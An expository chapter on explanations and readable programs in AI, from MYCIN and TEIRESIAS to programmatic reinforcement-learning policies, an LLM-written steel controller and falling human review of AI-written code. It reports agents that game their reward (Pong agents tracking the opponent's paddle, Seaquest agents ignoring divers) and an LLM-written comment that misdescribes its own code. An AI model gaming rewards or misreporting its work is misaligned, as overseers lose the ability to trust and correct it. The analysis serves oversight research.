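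MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects every rule that can conclude something about the organism's identity and tries them one by one. If a rule depends on a fact MYCIN doesn't have yet, finding that fact becomes a new goal, and MYCIN either tries the rules that could establish it or prompts the doctor for it. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the history tree, the record MYCIN keeps of this process. For each goal, the tree lists the question put to the doctor or the rules tried, along with whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed.

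MYCIN uses this tree to answer the commands WHY and HOW. In one consultation, it asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN goes one level up the tree and prints the rule that needs the answer, Rule 037. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, which are three of the rule's conditions. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, MYCIN will use the rule to conclude that the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN goes up another level and prints Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism.

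HOW leads down the tree instead. The doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN replies that it used Rule 027 to conclude this with a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor asks the same about the staining test, MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11. The program can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led to it and showing what prevented their use.

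These explanations are faithful because they come from a record of the rules MYCIN actually used, and the English text is translated from the same code the computer runs. Translation is easy because the rules are built from only 60 basic functions, each with an English template. However, the explanation software does not read the code of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that selects and applies the rules. Instead, Scott and colleagues wrote what they knew about the interpreter into separate routines, one for each type of question. If somebody changed the interpreter without updating these routines, MYCIN might give false explanations that looked just like the true ones.

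MYCIN's first explanations were for its programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Shortliffe added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in Lisp, the language MYCIN was written in. The team then realised that an English version would help doctors see why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

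### Tracing and repairing a fault with TEIRESIAS

Davis also wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that helps a medical expert correct MYCIN without a programmer. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, reports a complete session. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's bloodstream infection might come from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert answered that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS then led the expert back through the reasoning:

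1. It displayed Rule 184, which had produced the wrong answer. This rule gives weak support to *Pseudomonas* if the organism's family is unknown and the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The expert approved the rule but said that the family should not have been unknown. MYCIN should have concluded that it was Enterobacteriaceae.
2. It displayed the two rules that might have led to this conclusion, Rules 116 and 050, and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert said that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.
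3. The remaining possibility was that a rule was missing. The expert confirmed this, and TEIRESIAS asked for a rule that would identify the family as Enterobacteriaceae in this patient's case.

Davis contrasts this last request with asking an expert what a program should know about patients in general. The narrow request is much easier to answer because the expert can see the mistake, the facts of the case and all the rules the program used.

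The expert typed a new rule with two conditions, the type of infection and where in the body the sample came from. TEIRESIAS misread the rule at first, but it printed its interpretation in English, so the expert could find and correct the errors. TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with a statistical summary of six existing rules on the same subject. Rules with conditions on the infection and the source of the sample usually also had one on how the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS proposed a third condition, that the organism had entered through the gut, and the expert accepted it.

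Finally, TEIRESIAS reran the consultation with the doctor's earlier answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list, and the two missing bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, appeared. One new rule had corrected three errors because the rule that identifies those two bacteria also needed the family.

This is a much more precise repair than retraining a neural network. The expert knew what had caused the fault, and anyone who reads the new rule's three conditions can tell which patients it applies to. But the session was a demonstration in which Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule. The expert is called "Dr. Davis" in the transcript, so he presumably knew what the fault was before he searched for it. TEIRESIAS also re-ran the consultation for only one patient, although the new rule could change MYCIN's conclusions about others. It had proposed the gut as a condition because that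 was true of this patient, and Davis admits that the right condition may be more general.

Before storing the rule, TEIRESIAS prompted the expert to explain why it was needed. Davis included this step because experts on the project had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make very little sense, and had wondered why anyone had added it. The expert typed that MYCIN had failed to identify the bacterial family, which had allowed Rule 184 to produce a wrong conclusion. This explanation records which fault the rule repaired, but not why an infection that entered through the gut is likely to involve Enterobacteriaceae.

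### What MYCIN's rules left out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that much was missing from them. The rules had seemed to be good teaching material because they were in plain terms and MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports being completely surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. People who had not written the rules also found them difficult to modify.

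One rule about alcoholism illustrates the problem. It has five conditions:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions are true, the rule gives some support to two kinds of bacteria. Only the last condition is evidence for those bacteria, although all five look like evidence. The first three set the context and control the order in which MYCIN investigates, so that it settles whether the patient has bacterial meningitis before it considers particular bacteria. Forty rules begin with similar conditions. The fourth condition prevents MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

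Changing the order of the conditions in a MYCIN rule can change which questions the program asks, even though conditions joined by "and" mean the same thing logically in any order. If a newcomer tidies up the rule by moving alcoholism to the top, it will still support the same bacteria in the same patients, but MYCIN may now ask about drinking when the patient doesn't have meningitis. The order in which MYCIN tries rules for the same goal, however, is arbitrary, because it follows the rules' numbers. Somebody reading the rules can't tell that the order of conditions is deliberate and the order of rules is not.

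MYCIN's WHY command showed only which rule needed a piece of information and what that rule would conclude. It could not explain why MYCIN looked into meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule writers had never written down their strategy.

MYCIN's rules also left out the medical reasons behind them. For example, one rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients younger than 8, because the drug is deposited in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could repeat the rule but could not give this reason. Knowing the reason helps a doctor see when to break the rule, such as when an infection could kill the child, and lets a programmer write a similar rule for a new drug with the same effect.

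People can read such a program and work out what it will do, but it doesn't record what each part is for, why its authors believed it or what they assumed. The warehouse robot's three-line rule has the same gap, since anyone can read the figure of 2 metres but nothing shows that somebody chose it for a dry floor. Readable programs that computers learn from data also lack this information, as does code that AI systems write without documentation.

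When the reasons for rules are missing, the meaning of terms can also drift. MYCIN's rules originally used "significance" for one idea, but the term came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory culture. The rules that used the term still led to correct advice, so tests of MYCIN's performance would not have revealed the problem. It became apparent only when someone tried to understand or change the rules.

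Clancey's evidence comes from years of work on the project, including rebuilding MYCIN as a new system called NEOMYCIN. He did not run an experiment in which newcomers tried to modify the rules with and without the reasons behind them. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to help work out what their own rules were for, and it would have been harder without them.

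Experience in industry is consistent with this. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes R1, a rule-based program that worked out which components a customer's computer order required. The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, had failed three times to automate the job, partly because conventional programs made it hard to see how their parts interacted. R1 succeeded, eventually handling over 97% of orders for one family of computers, so explicit rules had an advantage over conventional code. But as R1 grew from about 700 rules to 3,500, it remained hard to maintain, although rules were supposed to make maintenance easier. Bobrow and colleagues do not attribute this difficulty to missing reasons, and a program that must keep up with new products will always need a lot of work.

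Clancey also credits MYCIN's simple format for part of its success. Every piece of knowledge took the same form, so the team could build and test the program quickly, at a time when researchers knew little about how experts reason. If the team had had to classify and justify every condition, it might have written far fewer rules.

### Writing down the strategy

One remedy is to take the strategy out of the individual rules and state it separately. Davis had already begun to do this with meta-rules, which set the order in which to use other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule has MYCIN try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention Gram-positive rods, another group of bacteria. The meta-rule leaves out the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes before unusual ones. A programmer would have to write another such meta-rule for every type of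 infection.

NEOMYCIN keeps its diagnostic strategy separate from its medical facts. Its meta-rules don't name any disease. For example, they have the program pursue the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones. A separate classification labels the causes of bacterial meningitis and other conditions as common or unusual. If doctors learn that a cause is more common than they had thought, a programmer can change its label without changing the strategy.

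Part of the problem remains in the meta-rules, because they also have an order, and Clancey acknowledges that some of NEOMYCIN's strategy is still hidden in it. Explanations also become harder to produce. MYCIN could print a rule in English and the doctor would recognise the patient's illness in it, but a general instruction to pursue unusual causes is not much use until somebody connects it to a particular case.

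### Recording a reason for each rule

The other remedy is to store a justification with each rule. Swartout points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that programmers need the justifying knowledge only while they write a program, so it does not appear in the finished code. Translating that code into English cannot recover it. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, therefore generated explanations from a record of the decisions made while writing a program, in this case one that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis.

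In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) used the recorded reasons for a program's rules to find errors in them. The program, the Dipmeter Advisor, infers the shape of underground rock from measurements taken in a borehole. One of its rules recognises a "late" fault, which formed after the surrounding rock had been compacted. The rule looks for a certain pattern, less than 50 feet long, just above the fault.

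The justification shows where the 50 feet came from. The pattern marks a layer of distorted rock, which the borehole crosses at an angle. If the layer is *t* feet thick and tilted by an angle *θ*, the length of borehole inside it is *t* / cos *θ*. On the Gulf Coast of the United States, such layers are less than 13 feet thick and tilted by less than 75 degrees. Since 13 / cos 75° is about 50, the pattern should be shorter than 50 feet. The rule leaves out the condition that the borehole must be on the Gulf Coast, because that condition rarely failed and the consequences were not disastrous when it did.

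Suppose geologists use the program in another region, where the distorted layers are up to 20 feet thick. A pattern there could be as long as 77 feet, and the rule would miss the fault. A programmer who has only the rule's text may raise the number 50 until the program gets this case right. With the justification, the programmer can see that either the thickness or the angle must be wrong for this region, and can ask a geologist to check both.

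Smith and colleagues designed their system to do this tracing automatically. Each link in the justification records how an error in one belief would affect the next. When the rule fails to recognise a late fault, the system can follow the links back and list the estimates that may be too low. It can therefore suggest which belief behind a rule is wrong, whereas TEIRESIAS relied on the expert to say which rule was wrong or missing.

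Recording reasons in such detail is a lot of work. Smith and colleagues wrote the justification for the late-fault rule by hand, and it contains dozens of linked beliefs for a rule of a few lines. Experts may also be unable to supply the reasons. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally thought through.

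A recorded reason can also be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but the rule of thumb still works. Believing the explanation does students little harm, though a programmer who derived new rules from it might well get them wrong.

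In the 1970s, the MYCIN team thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later described justifications as accounts of a design written after the fact, which help people interpret a rule and improve it later but do not prove it correct.

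## Learned behaviour rewritten as readable programs

Doctors could supply rules for MYCIN because they could explain roughly how they identify an infection, but nobody can explain in that way how to keep a two-legged robot upright. For such tasks, engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they go well, and adjusts its policy (its method of choosing actions) to get more reward. The policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, which makes it as hard to read and correct as the network in the warehouse robot.

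Instead of training a neural network, a computer can use trial and error to search for source code or a small decision tree that earns a high reward. Researchers call the result a programmatic policy. They hope it will capture behaviour that no expert could have written down, while remaining readable and editable by a programmer. The approach is uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 88 works up to 2024 that produced a readable policy, of which 27 used decision trees and eight used programs.

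### Searching a small language for a copy of a network

Searching for code is harder than adjusting weights. A small change to a weight usually changes the behaviour a little, so training can proceed in small steps, while a small change to a program may ruin it or do nothing. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by training a network first and then looking for a program that imitates it. Their task was to drive a simulated racing car, and the method worked as follows:

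1. The researchers wrote a grammar that defined which programs the search could consider. It allowed if-then-else statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering formula that corrects an error according to its present size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. The search had to find the numbers and the conditions for switching.
2. They trained a neural network to drive and recorded what it did during a lap.
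3. The search tried programs similar to its current best one and kept whichever came closest to the network's recorded actions.
4. The new program then drove the car. It made different mistakes from the network, such as steering toward a wall, and so reached situations that were not in the recording. The search added these situations, along with what the network would have done in them, and repeated step 3 until the program stopped improving.

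The program it found for the accelerator is a single if-statement. The target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The program sets the accelerator to 3.97 times the shortfall from that target, plus 0.01 times the sum of the last five shortfalls, plus 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed.

A reader can see at once from the program that only two of the car's 29 sensors affect the accelerator, whereas a programmer would need experiments to find this out from a network. But the program has the same gap as MYCIN's rules, because it doesn't explain why the car should slow down as soon as it leaves the centre line.

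The programs drove more slowly than the networks. On one training track a program took 61 seconds per lap and the networks took 54, and on another the program took 158 seconds and the networks 109. But the programs seemed to cope better with unfamiliar tracks. They completed four tracks that they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs did better on new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete the first training track, 76% also completed one new track and 69% another. All four networks that learned to complete the second training track also completed both new tracks they were tested on.

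A policy therefore does not have to be a program to work on new tracks. But slow driving may not fully explain success on new tracks. The program completed them even though it was faster on the first training track than the cautious networks, which averaged 77 seconds. More than half of the cautious networks also never learned to finish the track they trained on.

### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

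In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built named concepts into the policy before training it, rather than starting from a finished network. One of their tasks was the Atari game Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins.

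An ordinary network for Pong takes in the pixels on the screen and puts out a move. The concept-bottleneck agents reach a move in three stages:

1. A detector lists the objects on the screen, in this case the ball and the two paddles, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Functions chosen by the researchers calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
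3. An action selector chooses a move from these properties and relations. It is a small neural network during training, and the researchers then copy it into a decision tree with VIPER, an earlier method for turning networks into trees.

The name "bottleneck" refers to the fact that everything the agent uses has to pass through concepts that people can name.

The agents played well, but when the researchers followed the decisions in one tree, they found that it relied on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent constantly follows the ball, with a small delay. Across 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

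To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues tested the agents in a version of Pong in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary networks, in which nobody had noticed the fault. People had tried to explain such networks with importance maps, which colour the parts of the screen that influence a decision. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible reasons for a move, but they could not show that the networks were unable to play better than chance without seeing the opponent's paddle.

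The researchers repaired their agents by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. They also removed some concepts that they considered unimportant, such as colour. The new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. Their scores in the normal game, counted as points won minus points lost, were:

| Player | Average score in normal Pong |
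|---|---|
| Concept-bottleneck agents before the repair | 17.2 |
| Concept-bottleneck agents after the repair | 17.5 |
| Ordinary networks | 16.4 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Random moves | −20.7 |

The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is much smaller than the variation between runs, so a programmer could not have told the faulty agents from the repaired ones from these scores alone. Anyone could have tested an ordinary network with the opponent hidden, without reading a tree, but the tree gave the researchers a reason to try it.

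### Editing the program directly

Retraining can change the whole tree, so the programmers have to read and test it again. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, made a smaller repair without retraining. They turned a network's policy for Pong into a Python program with six tests, one of which used the height of the opponent's paddle, and replaced that variable with the height of the ball. The edited program played the normal game as well as before. It did equally well in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, a change that had caused other policies to fail.

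Kohler and colleagues also edited the program for the submarine game Seaquest. The manual tells players to rescue divers, but agents earn their reward by killing enemies, so they picked up divers and did not bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

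The Pong edit is better evidence for readable policies than the Seaquest edit, although the Seaquest numbers are more striking. A programmer could also put the diver line in front of an opaque network, just as the warehouse programmers could put a stop rule in front of theirs. The Pong edit requires the programmer to find the line that tests the opponent's height and make it test the ball's height instead, and a network has no such line.

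### A steel-rolling controller written by a language model

Researchers can now have a language model write the program, so they don't have to design a special language and search method for each task. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner in several passes. Before each pass, the controller decides how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The steel has to finish with the right thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of its crystals), without too much strain on the mill.

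In each round, the language model proposed three strategies in words, chose one and wrote it as a Python function. A simulator ran the function on eight jobs and returned detailed results, which the model used in the next round. The researchers ran 52 searches with 730 rounds in total. The best controller earned an average reward of 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand. On 81 other jobs it scored 60.9 against 46.7, and its average temperature error was 7.7 degrees, compared with 38.8. However, it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in those jobs, compared with four times for the handwritten controller.

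An expert in steel can read what the best controller does:

- If one permitted pass can remove all the remaining thickness, it makes that pass. Otherwise it makes a heavy pass if the grains are more than twice the target size, a moderate one if they are somewhat too large, and a light one if they are small enough.
- If the steel is more than 25 degrees too hot, it waits between 5 and 40 seconds, depending on the temperature.
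- It rolls slowly when the force exceeds 70% of the limit.

An engineer who thinks 70% is too cautious can change that number without editing the rules for thickness and waiting. The change may still affect later decisions, because a different rolling speed can change the temperature of the steel.

The code also contains a branch that never runs. A comment describes it as the conservative option, which splits the remaining reduction into two passes. The branch requires the remaining thickness to be less than the largest permitted pass, but in that case an earlier line has already ordered a single pass and ended the function. Someone who skimmed the comments would believe that the controller finishes gently in two passes. The comment is an unfaithful explanation, but a careful reader can expose it by comparing it with the lines around it, which isn't possible with a false explanation of a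 network.

Siboni and colleagues had too many programs to read each one carefully. One search produces dozens of candidates, and each can face a practically unlimited number of situations. They therefore added an automated audit that checks a program in about 0.05 seconds, partly by mathematical proof and partly by running it on 207 test inputs. For all 174 programs they audited, it proved that the controller never makes the slab thinner than the target, never exceeds the limit on the reduction per pass and never requests a negative reduction.

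The best controller passed this audit but could still get stuck. In one job it had to roll a slab from 100 millimetres down to 2, and it reached 5.400015 millimetres, leaving 3.400015 to remove. The mill's settings move in steps of 0.1 millimetres, so the largest permitted pass was 3.4 millimetres, slightly less than what remained, and the rule for a final pass did not apply. The controller fell back on its rule for a light pass, which called for a reduction of 5.4 × (1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>), or about 0.5 millimetres. The simulator ignores passes of less than 1 millimetre, so the slab did not change, and the controller repeated the same pass until the job ended.

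The controller got stuck in this way on 5 of 42 jobs that differed from those in the search. The audit could not detect the fault because none of its specifications required the controller to make progress. The lines responsible are short and legible, but to notice the fault, a reader would have had to imagine a slab 15 millionths of a millimetre too thick. Once the controller had failed, the cause was easy to find in those lines, and the researchers could state the missing specification in one sentence.

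The audit software had faults too. At first it wrongly reported a proof that 63 of the programs, including the best one, always remove more from a thicker slab. With a target of 5 millimetres, the best program can request a 2.0-millimetre pass for a slab 7.00 millimetres thick but only a 0.7-millimetre pass for one 7.05 millimetres thick. The software had used an outdated value of a variable, and the researchers discovered this only when they ran the software on all 174 programs.

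One way to avoid getting stuck is to keep several controllers, simulate each on every new job and use the best result. Two sets of four controllers completed 41 and 42 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs. Both sets are more reliable than the best single controller, but an engineer has to read four programs instead of one to understand the system.

### Google's scheduling rule

Google uses a program found by AI on a much larger scale. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models propose edits to existing code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user-supplied function runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the results so that later edits can build on successful and varied versions.

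One program AlphaEvolve found is a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that manages the computers in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. Besides performance, it named "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment" as advantages of human-readable code.

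Advocates of explanation promise programmers the first three of these benefits, and here a company gives them as reasons for using a system it depends on every day. The 0.7% measures how well the rule schedules jobs, not how much easier the rule is to debug or predict than a network would be.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026. In a testimonial quoted by InfoQ (2026), the software company JetBrains says engineers still own the "benchmark, review, and release decision". This is design-time control, but how useful the review is depends on what the engineers have to read. AlphaEvolve's programs can run to hundreds of lines, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve modified a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, adding random noise at several points,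 a threshold that rises and falls in cycles, and penalties that grow during the search. Each addition is easy to read, but their combined effect is hard to work out.

Users can ask AlphaEvolve to favour simple programs, and a language model then grades each candidate's simplicity. This may keep programs shorter, provided that the model's grades match what engineers find simple.

### What people have to give up

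A policy built from named concepts can use only the concepts it is given. Delfosse and colleagues took object positions from the game's memory, so their agents did not have to recognise a ball in an image. A list of objects is not enough in Ms. Pac-Man, because the player also has to find a way through a maze. When the researchers removed relations such as distance, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games. Networks were mostly unaffected because they can compute a distance from two positions.

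People can also remove concepts that an agent needs. When the researchers removed speeds, earlier positions and other concepts for the game Boxing, the agent's average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. An ordinary network scored 90.3. In most of the other games, the concept-bottleneck agents did as well as the networks or better. However, the comparison favours the agents, because they received exact positions, and in some games extra rewards, while the networks had to work from pixels.

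Small programs do not suit every task. Kohler and colleagues' trees, with up to 64 nodes, matched or beat the networks they had copied in six of eight Atari games, but could not control two simulated walking robots. In Tennis, a single tree of 64 nodes did worse than two trees of 32, one for each side of the net. Larger trees might do better still, but people soon lose track of them. Kohler and colleagues criticise VIPER because its trees can contain too many rules for a person to follow. Siboni and colleagues did not compare their steel controllers with neural networks, so their study does not show whether using readable code reduced performance.

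Even a short program can be hard to use for prediction. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present programs that decide how a factory should order its jobs. The programs choose between rules that factories already use, such as starting with the job that has the most work remaining. One program has only two conditions, and the first is

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

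where the letters stand for five concepts, such as AM for the share of machines that are available. A reader can tell that more available machines make this condition less likely to hold, which is the kind of prediction that Weld and Bansal ask for. Few people could say whether it holds at a given moment without a calculator.

Other programs are easy to calculate but combine quantities in strange ways. Kohler and colleagues trained a tree to copy an expert's schedule for fertilising maize, which prescribes 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Their program gives the same amounts at the same times, but one of its tests subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the weight of the crop's biomass. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible information. A farmer would still learn more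 from the original schedule, and a programmer adapting the program to another crop would not know how to change a test that subtracts days from nitrogen.

Some programs call a neural network for their hardest decisions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) store routine office tasks as code that calls a neural model to find a button or check what is on the screen, mainly to improve reliability and reduce cost. In one test with the model GPT-5.6 Terra, the stored programs succeeded in all three attempts on 50.4% of tasks, compared with 34.6% for an agent that planned every step afresh, and each run of the agent cost 67 times as much. A programmer can read the order of the steps, but if the program clicks the wrong button, the cause is in the neural model.

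### Readability as an assumption

Most of this research assumes, without testing, that people can understand the programs. Verma and colleagues define interpretability by the grammar in which the programs are written. Hu and colleagues argue that their programs are readable because they use named concepts and familiar scheduling rules. Siboni and colleagues state that an expert can inspect and modify the steel controller, but report no trial in which experts did so.

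Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate policies for Pong in several formats, and their programs received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. These ratings are opinions and do not test whether the practitioners understood the policies. The researchers also used running speed as a rough substitute for interpretability. Their programs took 79 microseconds per decision, while the networks took 466. But a program can be fast and still hard to understand, like Thompson's chess table, which takes almost no time to look up a move.

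Successful edits are better evidence, because a person who changes one variable and gets the intended result must have understood something about the program. But the people who edited the Pong program had created it, and they already knew about the opponent's paddle from the earlier study. Davis was in much the same position when he searched MYCIN for a rule he had deleted himself.

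## Human understanding of programs written by AI

The researchers studied their Pong program closely. Software companies now accept far more AI-written code than anyone could study in that much detail, and even readable code gives people little control if nobody has read it.

A program's text is readable if a competent person who took the time could work out from it what the program does. A person comprehends the program if they can say what it does, why it does it that way and when it will fail.

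Suppose a language model writes the warehouse robot's three-line rule, and a programmer releases it after checking only its test score. The rule is still readable, but the programmer hasn't read it, so they can't predict what the robot will do in a new situation any better than if a neural network controlled it. They could fix this by spending a minute reading the three lines, but reading a 100,000-line program could take months, and the program might have changed by then.

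People can also understand more about a program than its text contains, as MYCIN's developers did when they remembered why a rule had a certain condition. This understanding is lost when they forget or leave.

### How much code AI writes at the leading companies

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

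Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve this code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does not give a share, but reports that by mid-August, coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not their output, although Fortune (2026) described it as three days of "research output".

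People can approve code without understanding it, and some researchers say they have largely stopped reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, wrote that people there have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the model Astra to read what the first one produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common the experience is.

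Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff think Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025, but is now about as easy. People's review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so an AI reviewer can make software more reliable, but it helps engineers understand their software only if they read its reports.

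### How closely people review the code

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people on AI-assisted software development, found that 25% thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The share was about 10% to 13% among people with up to seven years of experience and about half among those with eight or more. All but one respondent had accepted AI code that was later found to contain a subtle bug. Careful readers reported this less often, but they also tended to be more experienced, which may partly explain the difference.

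Bodkin and colleagues measured code review directly in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review and comment on before they become part of the program. By the end of the period, about 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use, such as a note that a coding tool had added automatically. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

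People still reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of active contributors instead of pull requests. Comments fell much more. Reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code in early 2024, but by June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of that for pull requests without traces of AI and 36% for those with them.

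We would expect a decline of about that size if reviewers wrote as many comments as before while the amount of code nearly tripled. So reviewers may be working as hard as before, but each line gets less of their attention.

Human review was rarest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 but 24% in March 2026. Meanwhile, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues did not examine what the accounts submitted, so some of it may have been routine changes that needed little review.

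The data have other weaknesses. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the pull requests "without AI" certainly include some that AI wrote, which may be why comments declined in both groups. The line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read. Comments are also an unreliable measure of understanding, since a reviewer who understands a change and finds nothing wrong may leave none, and one who comments on the spelling of a variable may have understood nothing. The projects are also public, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their work in private code.

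The pattern seems to be different for companies' private code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work at 718 firms and estimated the effects of AI tools using differences in when the firms adopted them. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This does not necessarily contradict the open-source data, because a review of a larger change can contain more comments in total but fewer per line. The results do show that people at many firms still review code.

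### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

Reviewing code written by AI requires skills that programmers have traditionally learned by writing their own. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people still learn these skills when AI helps them write code. The study recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once.

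The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to work with or without an AI assistant. After a ten-minute warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using a short explanation of the concepts involved. The assistant had access to the participant's code and could produce a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It focused on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind Trio, because people need these skills to oversee code they did not write.

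The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's account of the experiment. The difference was largest for questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI ran into more errors, including errors in their use of Trio, and the researchers suspect that solving them taught participants how to debug.

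Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants with AI and sorted them by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
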